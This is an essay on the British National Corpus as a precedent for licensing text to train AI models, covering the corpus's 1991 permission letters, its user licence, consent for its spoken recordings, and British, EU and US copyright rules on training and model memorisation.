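# The British National Corpus as a precedent for consented AI training data

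## What permission is needed to copy text into a corpus or a training set

The British National Corpus (BNC) is a collection of about 100 million words of British English, 90% written and 10% spoken, which a British consortium built between 1991 and 1994 for the study of the language. Its makers obtained the written part mostly by writing to publishers, agents and authors to ask if they could store samples of their texts for free, and using the texts of those who agreed. Companies that make language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also need large collections of text, and they have taken much of theirs from the web without asking. Whether they could get it the way the BNC's makers did depends first on what they do with the text and who has the right to allow it.

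### Corpora and language models

A text corpus is a collection of texts selected and stored digitally so that people can search it and count what is in it. Dictionary makers and linguists use corpora to find out how often a word occurs, which words tend to appear near it, and whether it is typical of newspapers or novels. The makers of a national corpus try to represent a whole country's language, so they usually decide how much fiction, journalism or academic prose they want before they collect any. *The Written British National Corpus 2014* (Hawtin, 2018) describes the making of a successor to the written part of the BNC, with about 90 million words from a wide range of genres, published between 2010 and 2018. Lancaster University and Cambridge University Press compiled it because researchers were still using the 1990s texts to represent present-day English.

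A language model is a mathematical function that calculates a probability for each possible next piece of a text, using billions of adjustable numbers called weights. The US Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 3*, published in May 2025, explains training with a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice* that begins "There are few people in England". Software first cuts the sentence into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks, each with its own number. An English word averages about 1.3 tokens. The model then predicts each token from the tokens before it. At first the weights are random, so the predictions are worthless. The training program compares each prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly, so that "people", for example, becomes a little more probable after "There are few". Over an enormous quantity of text, these adjustments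 produce a general model of the language. Developers call this stage pre-training and usually follow it with fine-tuning, which takes far less text, often on a particular subject or for a particular task.

The two kinds of collection differ greatly in size. The BNC has about 130 million tokens. According to the Copyright Office, Google researchers trained a model in 2022 on more than two billion documents, including four million books. At roughly 80,000 words each, the books alone would be some 3,000 times the size of the BNC. Developers also choose their texts differently. Many start from Common Crawl, a free archive of more than 250 billion web pages, and use software to filter out what they do not want, so nobody considers most of the texts individually.

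Training is meant to teach a model patterns, but models also memorise some passages of their training text, meaning that they can reproduce them. Memorisation is more likely when the same text occurs many times in the data. The Copyright Office cites a test of Meta's Llama 3 on Noam Chomsky's nonsense sentence "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously". After "Colorless", the model gave "green" a probability of 20%, and it gave each later word a probability of more than 90%.

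Developers and rights holders disagree about how much memorisation matters. OpenAI told the Copyright Office that it is rare and "a bug, not a feature", and Meta pointed to a study that found a rate of about 1% in one model. The Office answered that even 1% may not be trivial when the training set, as in that study, holds more than 200 million documents. An author deciding whether to give permission also needs to know the risk to her own book, which may differ from the average. Repeated text is more likely to be memorised, which suggests that famous and much-quoted books run the greatest risk.

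### Why both involve copying

Copyright protects an author's expression but not facts or ideas. A table showing how often a novelist used the word "rather" copies nothing protected from the novels. But a computer needs a copy of the novels to count the words, and making that copy is the first step that needs permission.

Corpus makers copy a text when they scan it or key it in, and again when they distribute the corpus. AI developers make more copies, though fewer people see them. They download the text, convert it to other formats, save filtered versions, and move the result to fast storage for training. During training, the system also makes short-lived copies as it feeds the text to the model in batches. The US Copyright Office treats the lasting copies as clearly reproductions, even if the developer later deletes them, and thinks the short-lived ones may count too, depending on the hardware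 and software. In the Office's view, someone who copies the finished weights reproduces a book only if the model has memorised a substantial part of the book's protected expression.

Making any of these copies lawfully requires a licence, a legal exception, or a text whose copyright has expired. Using out-of-copyright texts is the simplest option but the least useful for modern prose, because copyright in a book in Britain and the European Union generally lasts until 70 years after the author's death. A corpus of present-day English cannot rely on such texts. A model cannot easily rely on them either, because, as the Copyright Office notes, training on older works can worsen performance on modern language tasks.

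A licence is permission from the rights holder, on whatever terms the two sides agree. It can be free or cost a great deal. The BNC asked for permission "gratis" in its letters. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists conditions found in AI licences, including limits on what the trained model may be used for and duties to credit sources, report on use or submit to audits. An author who uses an open licence, such as a Creative Commons licence, gives everybody permission in advance. People also grant licences with very little thought. Users of the message board Reddit accept terms of service that let the company license their posts, and it has made agreements with Google and OpenAI on that basis.

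A copyright exception allows certain copying without permission. International treaties require exceptions to pass a "three-step test": they must be confined to special cases, must not conflict with the normal exploitation of the work, and must not unreasonably harm the rights holder's legitimate interests. A government that wanted to let AI developers copy everything would have to argue that such an exception passes this test.

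### Who can say yes for a book

A rights holder is whoever can lawfully permit the copying. For a book, this is normally the author at first, but if the author wrote it as part of a job, the employer usually owns the copyright. The author can transfer the whole copyright to a publisher, as many academics have done with their articles. Novelists more often keep the copyright and grant the publisher particular rights by contract, such as the right to print the book in hardback and paperback in certain countries for a certain time. The author keeps any rights the contract does not grant.

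Older publishing contracts can leave it unclear whether the publisher or the author has the right to permit copying. An agreement from 1975 is unlikely to mention electronic storage, and one from 2015 is unlikely to mention AI training. General wording may or may not cover these uses, and the answer can differ between two books from the same publisher. A publisher that signs a permission form without checking the contract may be granting rights that belong to the author, and its signature would not necessarily protect the corpus maker or AI company if the author later objected. Asking both the publisher and the author is safer but takes longer.

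Permission may also have to come from people other than the author. An agent can often give it for a living author, and heirs give it for a dead one. Someone else may own the copyright in a poem or photograph reproduced in the book. British law also recognises a separate right in the typographical arrangement of a published edition, so scanning a page may copy the publisher's layout as well as the author's words, whereas retyping it copies only the words. Even an author who has sold the copyright keeps certain moral rights, which she can waive but not sell. These include the right to be named and the right to object to derogatory treatment of the work.

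### Authors who never answer

Suppose a novelist published one book in 1983, with a firm that has since closed, and kept the copyright. Someone who wants to copy the book writes to her last known address and gets no reply.

Under an opt-in rule, which the BNC followed, a text goes in only if its rights holder says yes. If a novelist does not reply to a letter asking for permission, her novel stays out. Under an opt-out rule, a text may go in unless its rights holder says no, so her novel may go in even if she never saw the letter. A collective licence covers the works of many rights holders and is sold by a body they have authorised to act for them. The buyer does not have to send thousands of separate letters, but the licence covers her novel only if she has authorised that body.

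An extended collective licence by law also covers rights holders who never joined the licensing body, though they can usually withdraw. A novelist who isn't a member would have her novel included, and the body would owe her a share of the money if she came forward. The Nordic countries have long used such licences for broadcasting and for putting library books online. Britain made them possible in 2013, provided that the body can show the government that it represents its sector well enough and that non-members can opt out.

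The choice between these rules hardly matters for a single novel, except to its author. A developer who wants millions of books would get no answer to many of its letters asking for permission, so the size of its collection would depend on whether silence counts as consent.

### The rules in Britain, the European Union and the United States

British law gives commercial developers few ways to copy text without permission. The *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988* allows "fair dealing", which is limited copying for purposes that Parliament has listed. One of these is non-commercial research, normally with an acknowledgement of the source. According to the Intellectual Property Office's *Exceptions to copyright* (2014), copying a whole work would not generally qualify. Since 2014 another provision, *Copies for text and data analysis for non-commercial research*, has let people copy whole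 works for computer analysis if they already have lawful access to them, and publishers cannot override it by contract. But it covers only non-commercial research, and the researcher may not give the copy to anyone else without the copyright owner's authorisation. The University of Sheffield's *Text and Data Mining (TDM)* guidance tells its researchers that they can normally publish word frequencies but must never share the underlying texts. A corpus like the BNC, which is made to be distributed, would therefore still need licences today. In March 2026 the UK government dropped its earlier preference for a broad exception with an opt-out, and it has not replaced it with another reform.

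The European Union also starts from the principle that copying needs permission, but it makes a much larger exception for text and data mining. A 2019 directive defines this as "any automated analytical technique aimed at analysing text and data in digital form" (quoted in Szpunar, 2026, *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). Member states must allow copying for this purpose where the copier has lawful access to the work. One exception covers scientific research. Another, in Article 4, is open to companies too, but rights holders can opt out of it, and for works online they must do so in machine-readable form. Lawyers have disputed whether training a model counts as mining. Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the EU's Court of Justice, took the view in November 2026 that training involves reproduction and that Article 4 generally permits it. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *EuGH-Gutachten*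 that this does not apply where the developer draws on obvious pirate sites. The judges often follow such opinions but do not have to.

The United States relies on fair use, a broad defence with no closed list of purposes. A court weighs four factors: the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the work; how much of it was copied; and the effect on the work's market or value. Commercial copying of entire books can in principle qualify, though it could not under either of the British research exceptions. This flexibility makes outcomes uncertain, because the copier has to prove the defence case by case. By March 2026 rights holders had reportedly brought more than 70 copyright cases over AI, most of them involving fair use. If the defence succeeds, the developer needed no permission. An author's silence therefore does not affect the defence, and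 even her refusal does not necessarily defeat it.

Which of these laws applies depends on where the copying takes place. Large AI companies told the UK government that they train their main models outside Britain, usually in the United States. A company that copies a British novel onto a server in California has to satisfy American law on that copy, even if the author and publisher are in London. British law might still apply to the finished model when somebody brings it into the country, if the model contains copies of protected works. The picture agency Getty Images has taken a claim against the AI company Stability AI to the Court of Appeal, but the law firm Pinsent Masons expects the ruling to leave part of the law unsettled (*Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*).

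## How the British National Corpus asked for free permission

Dictionary publishers started the British National Corpus (BNC) because they wanted better evidence of how people use words. Oxford University Press (OUP) led the consortium, which also included the dictionary publishers Longman and Chambers, the universities of Oxford and Lancaster, and the British Library. They began work in January 1991. The main public funders were the Department of Trade and Industry and the Science and Engineering Research Council, according to the *BNC User Reference Guide*, which Lou Burnard of Oxford University edited in 2007. The British Library and the British Academy added some money, and the publishers invested their own. Kilgarriff, Atkins and Rundell (2007), in *BNC Design Model Past its Sell-By*, put the budget at over a million pounds.

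The members wanted the corpus for more than dictionaries. In April 1991 Jeremy Clear, the project manager at OUP, listed its planned uses, which included linguistic research, language teaching, speech processing and artificial intelligence. The public funders supported the corpus mainly because they expected it to help computer research on English.

According to the University of Oxford's *Public dissemination of the British National Corpus*, the three publishers obtained the texts, digitised them and handled the permissions. Computing staff at Oxford then put the texts into a common format, and linguists at Lancaster used software to label each word as a noun, a verb and so on. So when a publisher received a request for permission, it came from another publisher.

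### Choosing the titles

The consortium decided which texts it wanted before it knew which ones it could use. Burnard explains in the design chapter of the *BNC User Reference Guide* that the consortium planned to take 60% of the written part from books, 30% from periodicals and 10% from other material, such as leaflets, letters and scripts. A quarter was to be "imaginative" writing, which mostly means fiction. Novels could date back to 1960, because people keep reading them for longer, but informative texts had to date from 1975 or later.

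Library studies students in Leeds picked about half the book titles at random from the 1992 edition of *Whitaker's Books in Print*, a catalogue of books on sale in Britain. They accepted a book only if it had a British publisher, consisted mainly of text, fell within the corpus's date range and cost less than a set price. The project later removed books by foreign authors. Its staff chose the other half to fill the targets for each category, using bestseller lists, literary prize shortlists, records of the most borrowed library books and the short-loan collections of seven university libraries. They took no more than 120,000 words from any one author.

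Choosing by category made refusals easier to cope with. The consortium needed a certain amount of social science, for example, but rarely one particular book, so if the publisher of an economics textbook said no, the staff could ask for a different textbook. Replacing titles did weaken the random half of the sample, though. The designers wanted that half as a control group to test the categories they had used for the other half, and it could serve this purpose properly only if the books they failed to get were much like the ones they got.

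### What the letters asked for

The consortium addressed its standard letters to publishers' permissions departments, which handle requests to reuse their books. Tracing every named author instead would have taken many more letters, because 1,322 of the 3,141 written texts in the 2007 edition have more than one.

The British National Corpus later put its letters online, in *Permissions Requests*, for other corpus builders to use. The first, which is undated, is from Simon Murison-Bowie, the project director at OUP. He explained what a corpus is, named the members of the consortium, mentioned the government grant, and asked the publisher to help create "an important national resource". He added that the project had done its best to find out who controlled the rights, and asked any publisher that didn't control them to tell him who did.

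The second letter is dated 21 May 1991 and bears the name of Ginny Frewer, a project assistant at OUP. It has spaces for an author, a title and an ISBN, so each copy dealt with one book. It seems to be the form that Murison-Bowie asked publishers to sign. If so, they may have received both letters in the same envelope.

Frewer asked for permission to use a sample of the book free of charge, anywhere in the world, until its copyright expired. Under current British law, permission for a book whose author dies in 2030 will last until the end of 2100. Frewer offered no way to withdraw the permission. It was non-exclusive, however, so the publisher could still license the same text to anyone else.

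In return, the consortium accepted several limits:

- It would store at most 40,000 words of any title.
- If a text was shorter than 40,000 words, it would first delete 10%, so that it never held a complete work.
- It would distribute the corpus only in electronic form, to researchers in universities, government or companies, and would charge only what copying and distribution cost.
- Everyone who received the corpus would have to accept an End User Licence, a contract that restricted what they could do with the texts.
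- It would keep a register of these people's names and addresses, which the rights holder could inspect on request.

The consortium also promised to acknowledge every contribution. The first edition came on three CD-ROMs. It cost £220 before tax, according to the British National Corpus' *BNC Frequently Asked Questions* (1995).

Some publishers controlled only part of the rights, perhaps because another firm had bought the American ones. They could tick boxes to show what they were able to grant. The project recorded such limits with the texts. *Encoding the British National Corpus* (Burnage and Dunlop, 1992) describes a header at the start of each file that gives the title, the publisher, any restrictions on use and the copyright holders around the world.

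The second letter came with a sheet headed "Some questions you might want answered", which covered whether the project was commercial, how the consortium would prevent misuse, what people would do with the corpus, and what fee it was offering. The consortium gave dictionaries, machine translation software and word-frequency statistics as typical uses. It promised that no product would contain a sample in its original form, and that anyone quoting from the samples would have to stay within fair dealing. On misuse, it pointed out that its members were publishers too, and were "as concerned as you" about electronic copying.

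The project seems to have kept changing the wording for some time. The *BNC Document Register*, a list of the project's working papers, includes a draft of the request form from 5 July 1991, six weeks after the date on Frewer's letter, and a final version from 19 June 1992. Publishers who signed early may therefore have agreed to slightly different terms from those who signed later.

### Why the consortium paid nothing

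The question sheet gave three reasons for offering no fee. The BNC was a not-for-profit research project, each text would make up no more than 0.04% of the corpus, and the samples were included only as examples of language in use.

The consortium did not set out to profit from the corpus itself, but three of its members sold dictionaries, and the sheet stated that they were investing because they had an interest in better tools for studying the language. All three used the corpus for their dictionaries, and the University of Oxford describes it as a "unique selling point" for them. A novelist might reasonably have asked why she should help Longman sell dictionaries without being paid. The consortium could have replied that the corpus was "pre-competitive", a term for research that companies share before they compete with the products they make from it. Other firms could also apply for the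 corpus and would pay only the cost of the copy.

The figure of 0.04% is correct, since 40,000 words are 0.04% of 100 million, but it is a maximum. In the 2007 edition the average sample from a book is about 35,600 words, or 0.036% of the corpus. The figure is a weak argument for paying nothing, because every contributor's share was tiny but together they supplied the whole written part. A small share justifies a small fee. Paying £25 for each of the 3,141 written texts would have cost the consortium about £79,000, less than 8% of a budget of a million pounds. Administering the payments would have added to the cost, and an offer of money might have led some publishers to haggle. The argument also favours the collector more as a collection grows. A company that copied four million books could use it to offer each author practically nothing.

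The argument about language in use is stronger. The consortium wanted a novel as a specimen of English, and another novel of the same kind would usually have done just as well, so few rights holders could demand payment. The corpus was also unlikely to replace purchases of the book, because it held only part of the text and the licence forbade users to pass it on. Publishers had good reason to agree because they lost very little, but this does not show that the sample was worth nothing to the consortium.

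### How much text it obtained

Some rights holders refused, and others did not answer even after the project prompted them. In both cases, the consortium left the text out or found a replacement.

The project's main accounts do not show how often this happened. Neither Burnard's guide nor the description of how the corpus was built in Aston and Burnard (1997), *The BNC Handbook*, gives the number of requests, refusals or unanswered letters, or the staff time and money spent on permissions. Kilgarriff and colleagues call obtaining permission the "most painful part" of creating the BNC, which is the best evidence that the work was hard. One of them, Sue Atkins, was well placed to know because she had written the project's design paper, *Corpus Design Criteria* (1992), with Clear and Nicholas Ostler.

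A British project from a few years later gives some idea of what the work may have involved. Between 1996 and 1998, Project ACORN at Loughborough University asked 85 publishers if it could digitise journal articles for students. It had to chase 78% of them an average of six times each, or about 400 reminders in total. Those publishers probably had more reason to hesitate than the ones the BNC approached, because students would read the articles in full and might otherwise have needed copies from the publisher. But many needed several reminders before they dealt with the request at all, and there is no obvious reason why publishers would have dealt with a letter about a corpus any sooner.

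Frewer's letter mentioned 7,000 to 8,000 other samples, but the 2007 edition contains only 4,049 texts, of which 908 are spoken. The corpus still has about 98 million words, close to its target, so the main difference is that the samples are longer than planned. They average about 24,000 words, whereas 7,500 samples would have averaged about 13,000. The lower number of texts therefore doesn't show that half of the rights holders refused. The consortium may have taken longer samples because too few publishers agreed, or because scanning one long extract is less work than scanning two short ones.

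The number of texts also differs from the number of permissions, because the project often divided one issue of a newspaper into several texts, with the business stories in one and the leisure stories in another, and a single publisher could sign for many books. The written part of the 2007 edition is made up as follows.

| Type of material | Planned share | Texts | Words (millions) | Actual share of words |
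|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 60% | 1,411 | 50.3 | 57.2% |
| Periodicals | 30% | 1,208 | 28.6 | 32.5% |
| Other published, unpublished and scripted material | 10% | 522 | 9.1 | 10.3% |
| All written texts | 100% | 3,141 | 88.0 | 100% |

The first edition was slightly different. Aston and Burnard count 1,488 books and 1,167 periodicals in it, with 79 written texts unclassified.

These shares are close to the plan, so the consortium got roughly the mixture of books and periodicals it wanted despite refusals. It fell short on imaginative writing, which makes up 22% of the written words in the first edition and 19% in the 2007 edition, against a target of 25%. Permissions may be part of the reason, because novelists often keep their copyright, and a request for a novel was therefore more likely to have to go from the publisher to an agent or the author. But the project did not record why it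 fell short, and the drop between editions suggests that some of the shortfall comes from how its staff classified the texts.

The consortium did not keep exactly to the limits in its letter. It had promised to store no more than 40,000 words of a title, but the guide gives 45,000 as the maximum. It had also promised never to hold a complete text, yet the guide classes 270 of the written texts as whole texts, which contain 6.5 million words, about 7% of the written part. Some of these may be unpublished papers or other material for which the project agreed different terms, since the permission form had a space for an ISBN and was poorly suited to documents such as office memos. An author could not easily have found out whether her book was among the whole texts, because the register she was entitled to inspect would have shown who had the corpus but not how much of her book was in it.

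### Why so many publishers agreed

The project's staff attributed their success partly to good contacts in British publishing and to being "in some sense a nationally funded initiative", and partly to the care they took to show rights holders that they would respect their rights. These explanations are plausible, but the staff were judging their own work, and without a refusal rate it is hard to know how successful they were. They also never tested different approaches on different publishers, so which factor mattered most is a matter of judgement.

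The contacts probably helped a great deal. OUP, Longman and Chambers owned many copyrights and would have suffered too if electronic copies had circulated freely, so other publishers had good reason to believe them when they said they took the danger seriously. The same letter would have been much less convincing from a university department or a software company.

Frewer wrote that the consortium had also "consulted fully" with the Publishers' Association, the Society of Authors, the Writers' Guild of Great Britain and the Association of Authors' Agents, and that all four supported the project. These trade bodies could not give permission on behalf of their members, so the consortium still had to ask for every book. But they represented both publishers and authors, so an employee in a permissions department who was unsure about an unfamiliar request could see that they had already looked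 at it, and had less need to ask a lawyer.

People at these organisations seem to have helped with the wording. Burnard's guide thanks Charles Clark, Clive Bradley and Mark Lefanu among the project's outside consultants, but doesn't describe what each did. Clark very probably advised on the draft request form, the draft licence, or both, because the document register shows that Murison-Bowie wrote to him at the Publishers' Association on 3 July 1991, two days before the date of those drafts. Bradley was then chief executive of the same association, and Le Fanu (his own spelling) ran the Society of Authors. They may have arranged their organisations' support, commented on the terms, or both.

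Public funding allowed the consortium to present the request as a favour to the country. Murison-Bowie used the phrase "national resource", and he could point to a government grant and the British Library's partnership. The promise to supply the corpus to other researchers at cost supported this appeal, which would have been much less persuasive if the publishers had planned to keep the corpus for themselves.

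The letters are clear and polite, and they deal with the objections a publisher was likely to raise. Good wording cannot have been enough, because the Written BNC2014 team used much the same method two decades later and largely failed. The limits set out in the letters probably mattered more than their tone. The consortium offered no money, but it agreed to work with incomplete texts and to restrict everyone who used them. This made the corpus less useful for research. In a 2012 lecture in Tokyo, Geoffrey Leech, who led Lancaster's part of the project, called the BNC both a triumph and a failure. One of the failures he listed was that it hardly ever contains complete texts, according to hellog's *BNC の強みと弱み* (2012), a post on a Japanese blog about the history of English.

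The timing also helped, because in 1991 the web barely existed and most publishers did not sell text for computer analysis. Burnage and Dunlop found much less usable electronic text than the project had expected, so the consortium had to scan or type most of what it used. A publisher that gave away a sample was therefore not undercutting its own product, and it had no going rate to compare with an offer of no payment.

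### The people on the tapes

The consortium made a very different agreement with the people who supplied its spoken English. About 4.2 million words of the corpus are everyday conversation. To collect them, Longman hired the British Market Research Bureau, which recruited 124 adults of varied ages and social classes from across the United Kingdom. Each carried a portable tape recorder for two to seven days, recorded all conversations except telephone calls, and wrote down details of the conversations in a booklet.

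The 124 recruits each received a £25 gift voucher, so the vouchers would have cost £3,100 in total. The recruits' letter described the voucher as a token of appreciation, but also as given "in consideration of the rights you have granted". "Consideration" is the legal term for what one side of a contract gives in return for what it gets. In exchange, the recruits signed a form under which "all rights of any description" in the recordings would belong to the British National Corpus. By contrast, the publisher of a novel got no money but kept the copyright and allowed only one use of part of the book.

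The people they talked to, well over a thousand of them, got no voucher. Many did not know at the time that they were being recorded, because the project wanted natural speech and people tend to talk differently when they know. The person carrying the recorder told them about it, after the conversation if possible, and explained the purpose. If anybody was unhappy, the project erased the recording. This is closer to an opt-out than to the opt-in rule for books, although the project did make sure that people heard about the recording. Objecting meant complaining face to face to a friend or relative who had just taped them, so some people who disliked the idea probably let it pass.

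The project promised everyone anonymity and removed full names and addresses from the transcripts. For years, people could hear the tapes only at the British Library's sound archive. Then the library digitised them, and Oxford's Phonetics Laboratory published the recordings online for anyone to hear. The examination board OCR has also used transcripts of the conversations in its English papers. These uses arguably fit the recruits' letter, which mentioned scientific study and publication by language researchers and writers of educational materials. But someone who agreed to carry a tape recorder in the early 1990s could hardly have expected strangers all over the world to listen. The laboratory anonymised the recordings before publishing them, but a friend could still recognise a speaker's voice.

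## What the British National Corpus licences allow, and whether that includes training a model

The publishers who gave samples of their books to the British National Corpus (BNC) kept their copyright, so anyone who uses the samples needs permission that originates with them. Two contracts provide that permission. In the Permissions Request, the rights holder allows the consortium to put the sample in the corpus and license it to others. In the second contract, the consortium lets a user work with the whole corpus. The request letters call this the End User Licence, and its current text is online as the BNC Consortium's *BNC User Licence*. According to its opening lines, the text providers "have empowered" the consortium to grant it "under a separate agreement".

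The consortium cannot license rights it did not receive. If a publisher ticked a box to show that it controlled only the British rights in a novel, the consortium could not license that sample to a researcher in Tokyo, however it worded the End User Licence. The same limit applies to kinds of use, so a company that wants to train a language model on the BNC has to consider what publishers agreed to in the early 1990s as well as the licence it accepts today.

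The consortium enclosed a copy of the End User Licence with its request, so before signing, publishers could read what users would be allowed to do. They may not all have read the same version, because the British National Corpus lists a draft dated 5 July 1991, later than the surviving letter, and a revision dated 11 November.

### What users may do with the texts

Clause 2a lets users work with the corpus "for the purposes of linguistic research and/or the development of language products". The licence does not define a language product, though dictionaries and translation software are obvious examples. Users may be academics or "researchers in commercial institutions".

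An organisation may give the corpus only to its own research group, meaning the employees it has authorised to work on the corpus. They can install it on their office and home computers and make backups. Under clause 2c, they must not copy or publish any part of the corpus, or give anyone else access to it, except as the licence allows. They also cannot sell, rent out or transfer it.

Clause 2f is much more permissive about what users learn from the corpus. It does not restrict how they use their "Results", which the licence defines as the results of work they perform on the corpus in the course of research. But they may not publish or commercially exploit extracts beyond what fair dealing permits. In a 1999 conference abstract, Burnard gave the example of using the corpus to find out in what social situations "wicked" is a term of approval. A dictionary publisher could find the answer in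 the BNC and sell a dictionary containing it, but could not print several pages of a novel to illustrate it.

Companies and researchers have used this freedom widely. The uses listed by the University of Oxford include word frequencies that a data marketplace offered under a Creative Commons licence, and bilingual dictionaries that the Indian government was developing with Longman's parent company in eleven Indian languages. Sharp Laboratories of Europe used BNC data to build Just the Word, an online writing aid that one user described checking every day to see which words go together.

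Clause 2g gives users no right, beyond fair dealing, to reproduce the texts or to use any part of them "in commercial products or services". Too broad a reading of this would contradict clause 2a, because almost any language product developed from the corpus makes some use of its texts. The two clauses are consistent if a company may use the texts to develop a product but may not include them in it. Oxford, which distributes the corpus for the consortium, similarly explains on the British National Corpus' *Licence* page that users may exploit the results of their research commercially, but not the texts.

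The remaining clauses deal mostly with keeping track of copies. Users must keep a written record of every copy and its location, and show it to the consortium on request. They must protect the files against unauthorised access, and erase or secure them when a project becomes inactive. The licence lasts ten years, after which users can apply to renew it annually, and either side may end it with a month's notice. If it ends for any reason, the user must erase all copies, and an authorised officer must confirm this in writing. The consortium can therefore withdraw the corpus from a user, although the request letter gave publishers no way to withdraw a book.

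Clause 7 reserves all other rights to the text providers. A publisher is not a party to the user's contract, but it could sue for copyright infringement if a user went beyond the permission. The consortium offers users no indemnity (a promise to cover their losses) if this happens. The risk is small for a linguist, but a company about to spend millions of pounds on training a model would probably want better protection.

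### How access widened

At first, the consortium restricted access to the corpus much more than the End User Licence suggests. When it announced the first release in May 1995, it offered the corpus "under academic licence within the European Union only", according to the British National Corpus' *Updated BNC FAQ* (1995). The FAQ allowed any non-commercial use, and the consortium would discuss other uses separately. Some conditions protected "the interests of the commercial partners", presumably the three dictionary publishers, who would not have wanted their rivals to get the corpus too cheaply. A company using the corpus under today's licence may therefore have more freedom than one that applied in 1995.

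The British government, which had helped pay for the corpus, seems to have been at least partly responsible for the European limit. The request letters had sought worldwide permission from the start, but Burnard reported that distribution outside the EU had to wait until the government agreed to it in 1998. By March 2001, Oxford was shipping a revised edition to users anywhere (Burnard, 2001, *BNC World Edition now available*). It cost £50 for one person, less than a quarter of the first edition's price, or £250 for a network of up to 50.

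The first release had 4,124 texts, but the British National Corpus' *Design of the corpus* counts 4,054 in the World Edition. The consortium may have removed the other 70 because it lacked worldwide rights to them. Each text's file recorded any limits on its rights, so the staff would have known which to remove. But the design document gives no reason, and some of the missing texts may have been duplicates. The 2007 edition has five fewer texts than the World Edition, and *BNC XML now available* (Burnard, 2007) describes it as correcting duplicated and miscategorised texts. Even if the consortium removed all 70 because it lacked the rights, it kept more than 98% of its texts when it extended distribution to the whole world. Asking for worldwide permission at the beginning probably saved it from sending thousands more letters later.

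Oxford made the corpus free to download in 2014. Wynne (2014) explained in *News about the British National Corpus* that the conditions of use had not changed, and that anyone who had already paid could treat the permission as valid "in perpetuity". This seems to conflict with the licence's fixed term, which was five years for earlier editions and ten for the 2007 edition. According to Oxford's own summary, the university has no power to alter the standard conditions, though the consortium may have approved the change. Nobody seems likely to pursue a linguist for using an expired licence, but a company that relied on an informal assurance would be taking a larger risk.

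The Literary and Linguistic Data Service, a repository at Oxford, now distributes the corpus. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* states that users must log in, usually through their university, to get texts with a restricted licence. The record for the University of Oxford's *British National Corpus, Baby edition*, a four-million-word sample, states that clicking to download implies acceptance of the licence. The service requires only an email address from a user's institution, so a publisher may learn less from its login records than from the register of names and addresses that the consortium had promised.

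### Whether a language model is a "language product"

In ordinary English, a language model is a product that deals with language. Commercial users may obtain the corpus and sell what they develop from it. If a trained model's weights count as "Results", clause 2f lets a company use them as it likes, as long as they contain no extracts from the corpus.

The history of the project gives this reading some support. Clear's planning paper of April 1991 lists artificial intelligence, natural language processing (NLP) and information retrieval among the expected uses, and the 1995 FAQ recommends the corpus for exercising "NLP systems of all kinds". Statistical language models already existed in 1991. Speech recognition researchers used them to estimate which word was likely to come next, based on counts of short word sequences in a large body of text. Building such a model from the BNC would have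 been a normal use of the corpus.

But the planning paper was an internal working document. The consortium's list of enclosures for publishers includes a leaflet, the End User Licence and the question sheet, but not this paper. English courts generally interpret a contract as a reasonable person with the parties' background knowledge would have understood it when they made it. One side's internal plan is therefore weak evidence of what the other side agreed to.

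What the publishers did read is more helpful to a developer than one might expect. The question sheet says that uses will "typically include" dictionaries, machine translation software and word statistics, which suggests that the list is not complete. *BNC Permissions Requests* shows that the sheet also mentions "other types of natural language processing". The letter describes the corpus as a resource for "research in speech and language technology". The sheet also stresses that researchers are interested in the corpus as a whole, for what it shows about the language, rather than in any particular sample, and someone who trains a model could say much the same.

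None of the uses on the sheet, however, produces a substitute for the texts in the corpus. A dictionary or a table of word frequencies cannot replace a novel, and translation software produces a new version of a text that the user already has. A modern language model can write a story or explain economics, so people may read its output instead of the books that helped to train it. Publishers had little reason to consider this in 1991, when they decided they could safely give a sample away. The consortium's description of the corpus as "pre-competitive" also fits a laboratory experiment much better than a finished chatbot, although the End User Licence expressly allows users to develop products.

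One could object that permission does not lapse whenever technology improves. A publisher that allowed "the development of language products" without listing them accepted that some would be new, and nobody thinks a dictionary app needs fresh permission because the 1991 letters did not mention smartphones. This is a good argument against limiting the licence to the three examples on the question sheet, but it is weaker for a product that changes what the publisher is giving up. A dictionary app does no more harm to a novelist than a printed dictionary does, but a machine that writes fiction might do more.

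The licence therefore probably allows a university or a company to train a model for research, test it and publish the findings. It may also allow a company to sell a model with a narrow task, such as correcting grammar or recognising speech, if the model cannot reproduce the texts. It is much less likely to allow a company to sell a general-purpose chatbot. The wording of clause 2a is broad enough to cover one, but a court would also have to find that publishers had agreed to something of this kind when they signed, and a publisher could reasonably argue that it had not.

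If training a model counts as computer analysis under the 1988 Act's exception for non-commercial research, some researchers in Britain, such as an Oxford linguist, could train one on the BNC even if the licence forbade it.

### Whether a trained model contains the texts

Even if the licence allows training, clauses 2c and 2f may prevent a company from releasing the model. If the model can reproduce long passages from the corpus, its users may have access to part of the texts, and the company may be exploiting extracts commercially. Oxford's *Licensing conditions* page for the British National Corpus already warns that a public server for searching the corpus risks infringing copyright if it provides more than brief citations, such as single sentences. A chatbot that recited three paragraphs of a novel would go well beyond that limit, and would probably fall outside fair dealing too, particularly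 if it did not name the author.

Two court judgments from November 2025 reached different conclusions on whether a model contains copies of its training material. In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty had dropped its claim over the training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It still argued that the image generator Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" of its photographs, and that Stability AI had brought the model into the country. In the High Court in London, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, could in principle be an infringing copy, but held that Stable Diffusion was not one because its weights did not store or reproduce the photographs. Getty appealed.

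A week later, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case about the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for songwriters and composers, had shown that ChatGPT reproduced much of the lyrics in response to simple requests. The court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of the lyrics, even if only as numerical values spread through the weights, because the models could reliably turn those values back into text. It also held that the exception for text and data mining did not apply, because memorising a song goes further than analysing it. The judgment was not final when the court issued it.

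The judges took different approaches, but their evidence also differed. The London court found that the model in its case did not store the works, while the Munich court had seen the model output the lyrics. If a model output the text of a BNC novel, an English judge could distinguish the case from Getty's without disagreeing with that decision. English law governs the End User Licence, and only English courts can hear disputes about it, so the Munich ruling would at most be persuasive in such a dispute. But a publisher suing for copyright infringement over a model sold in Germany would not have to rely on the licence.

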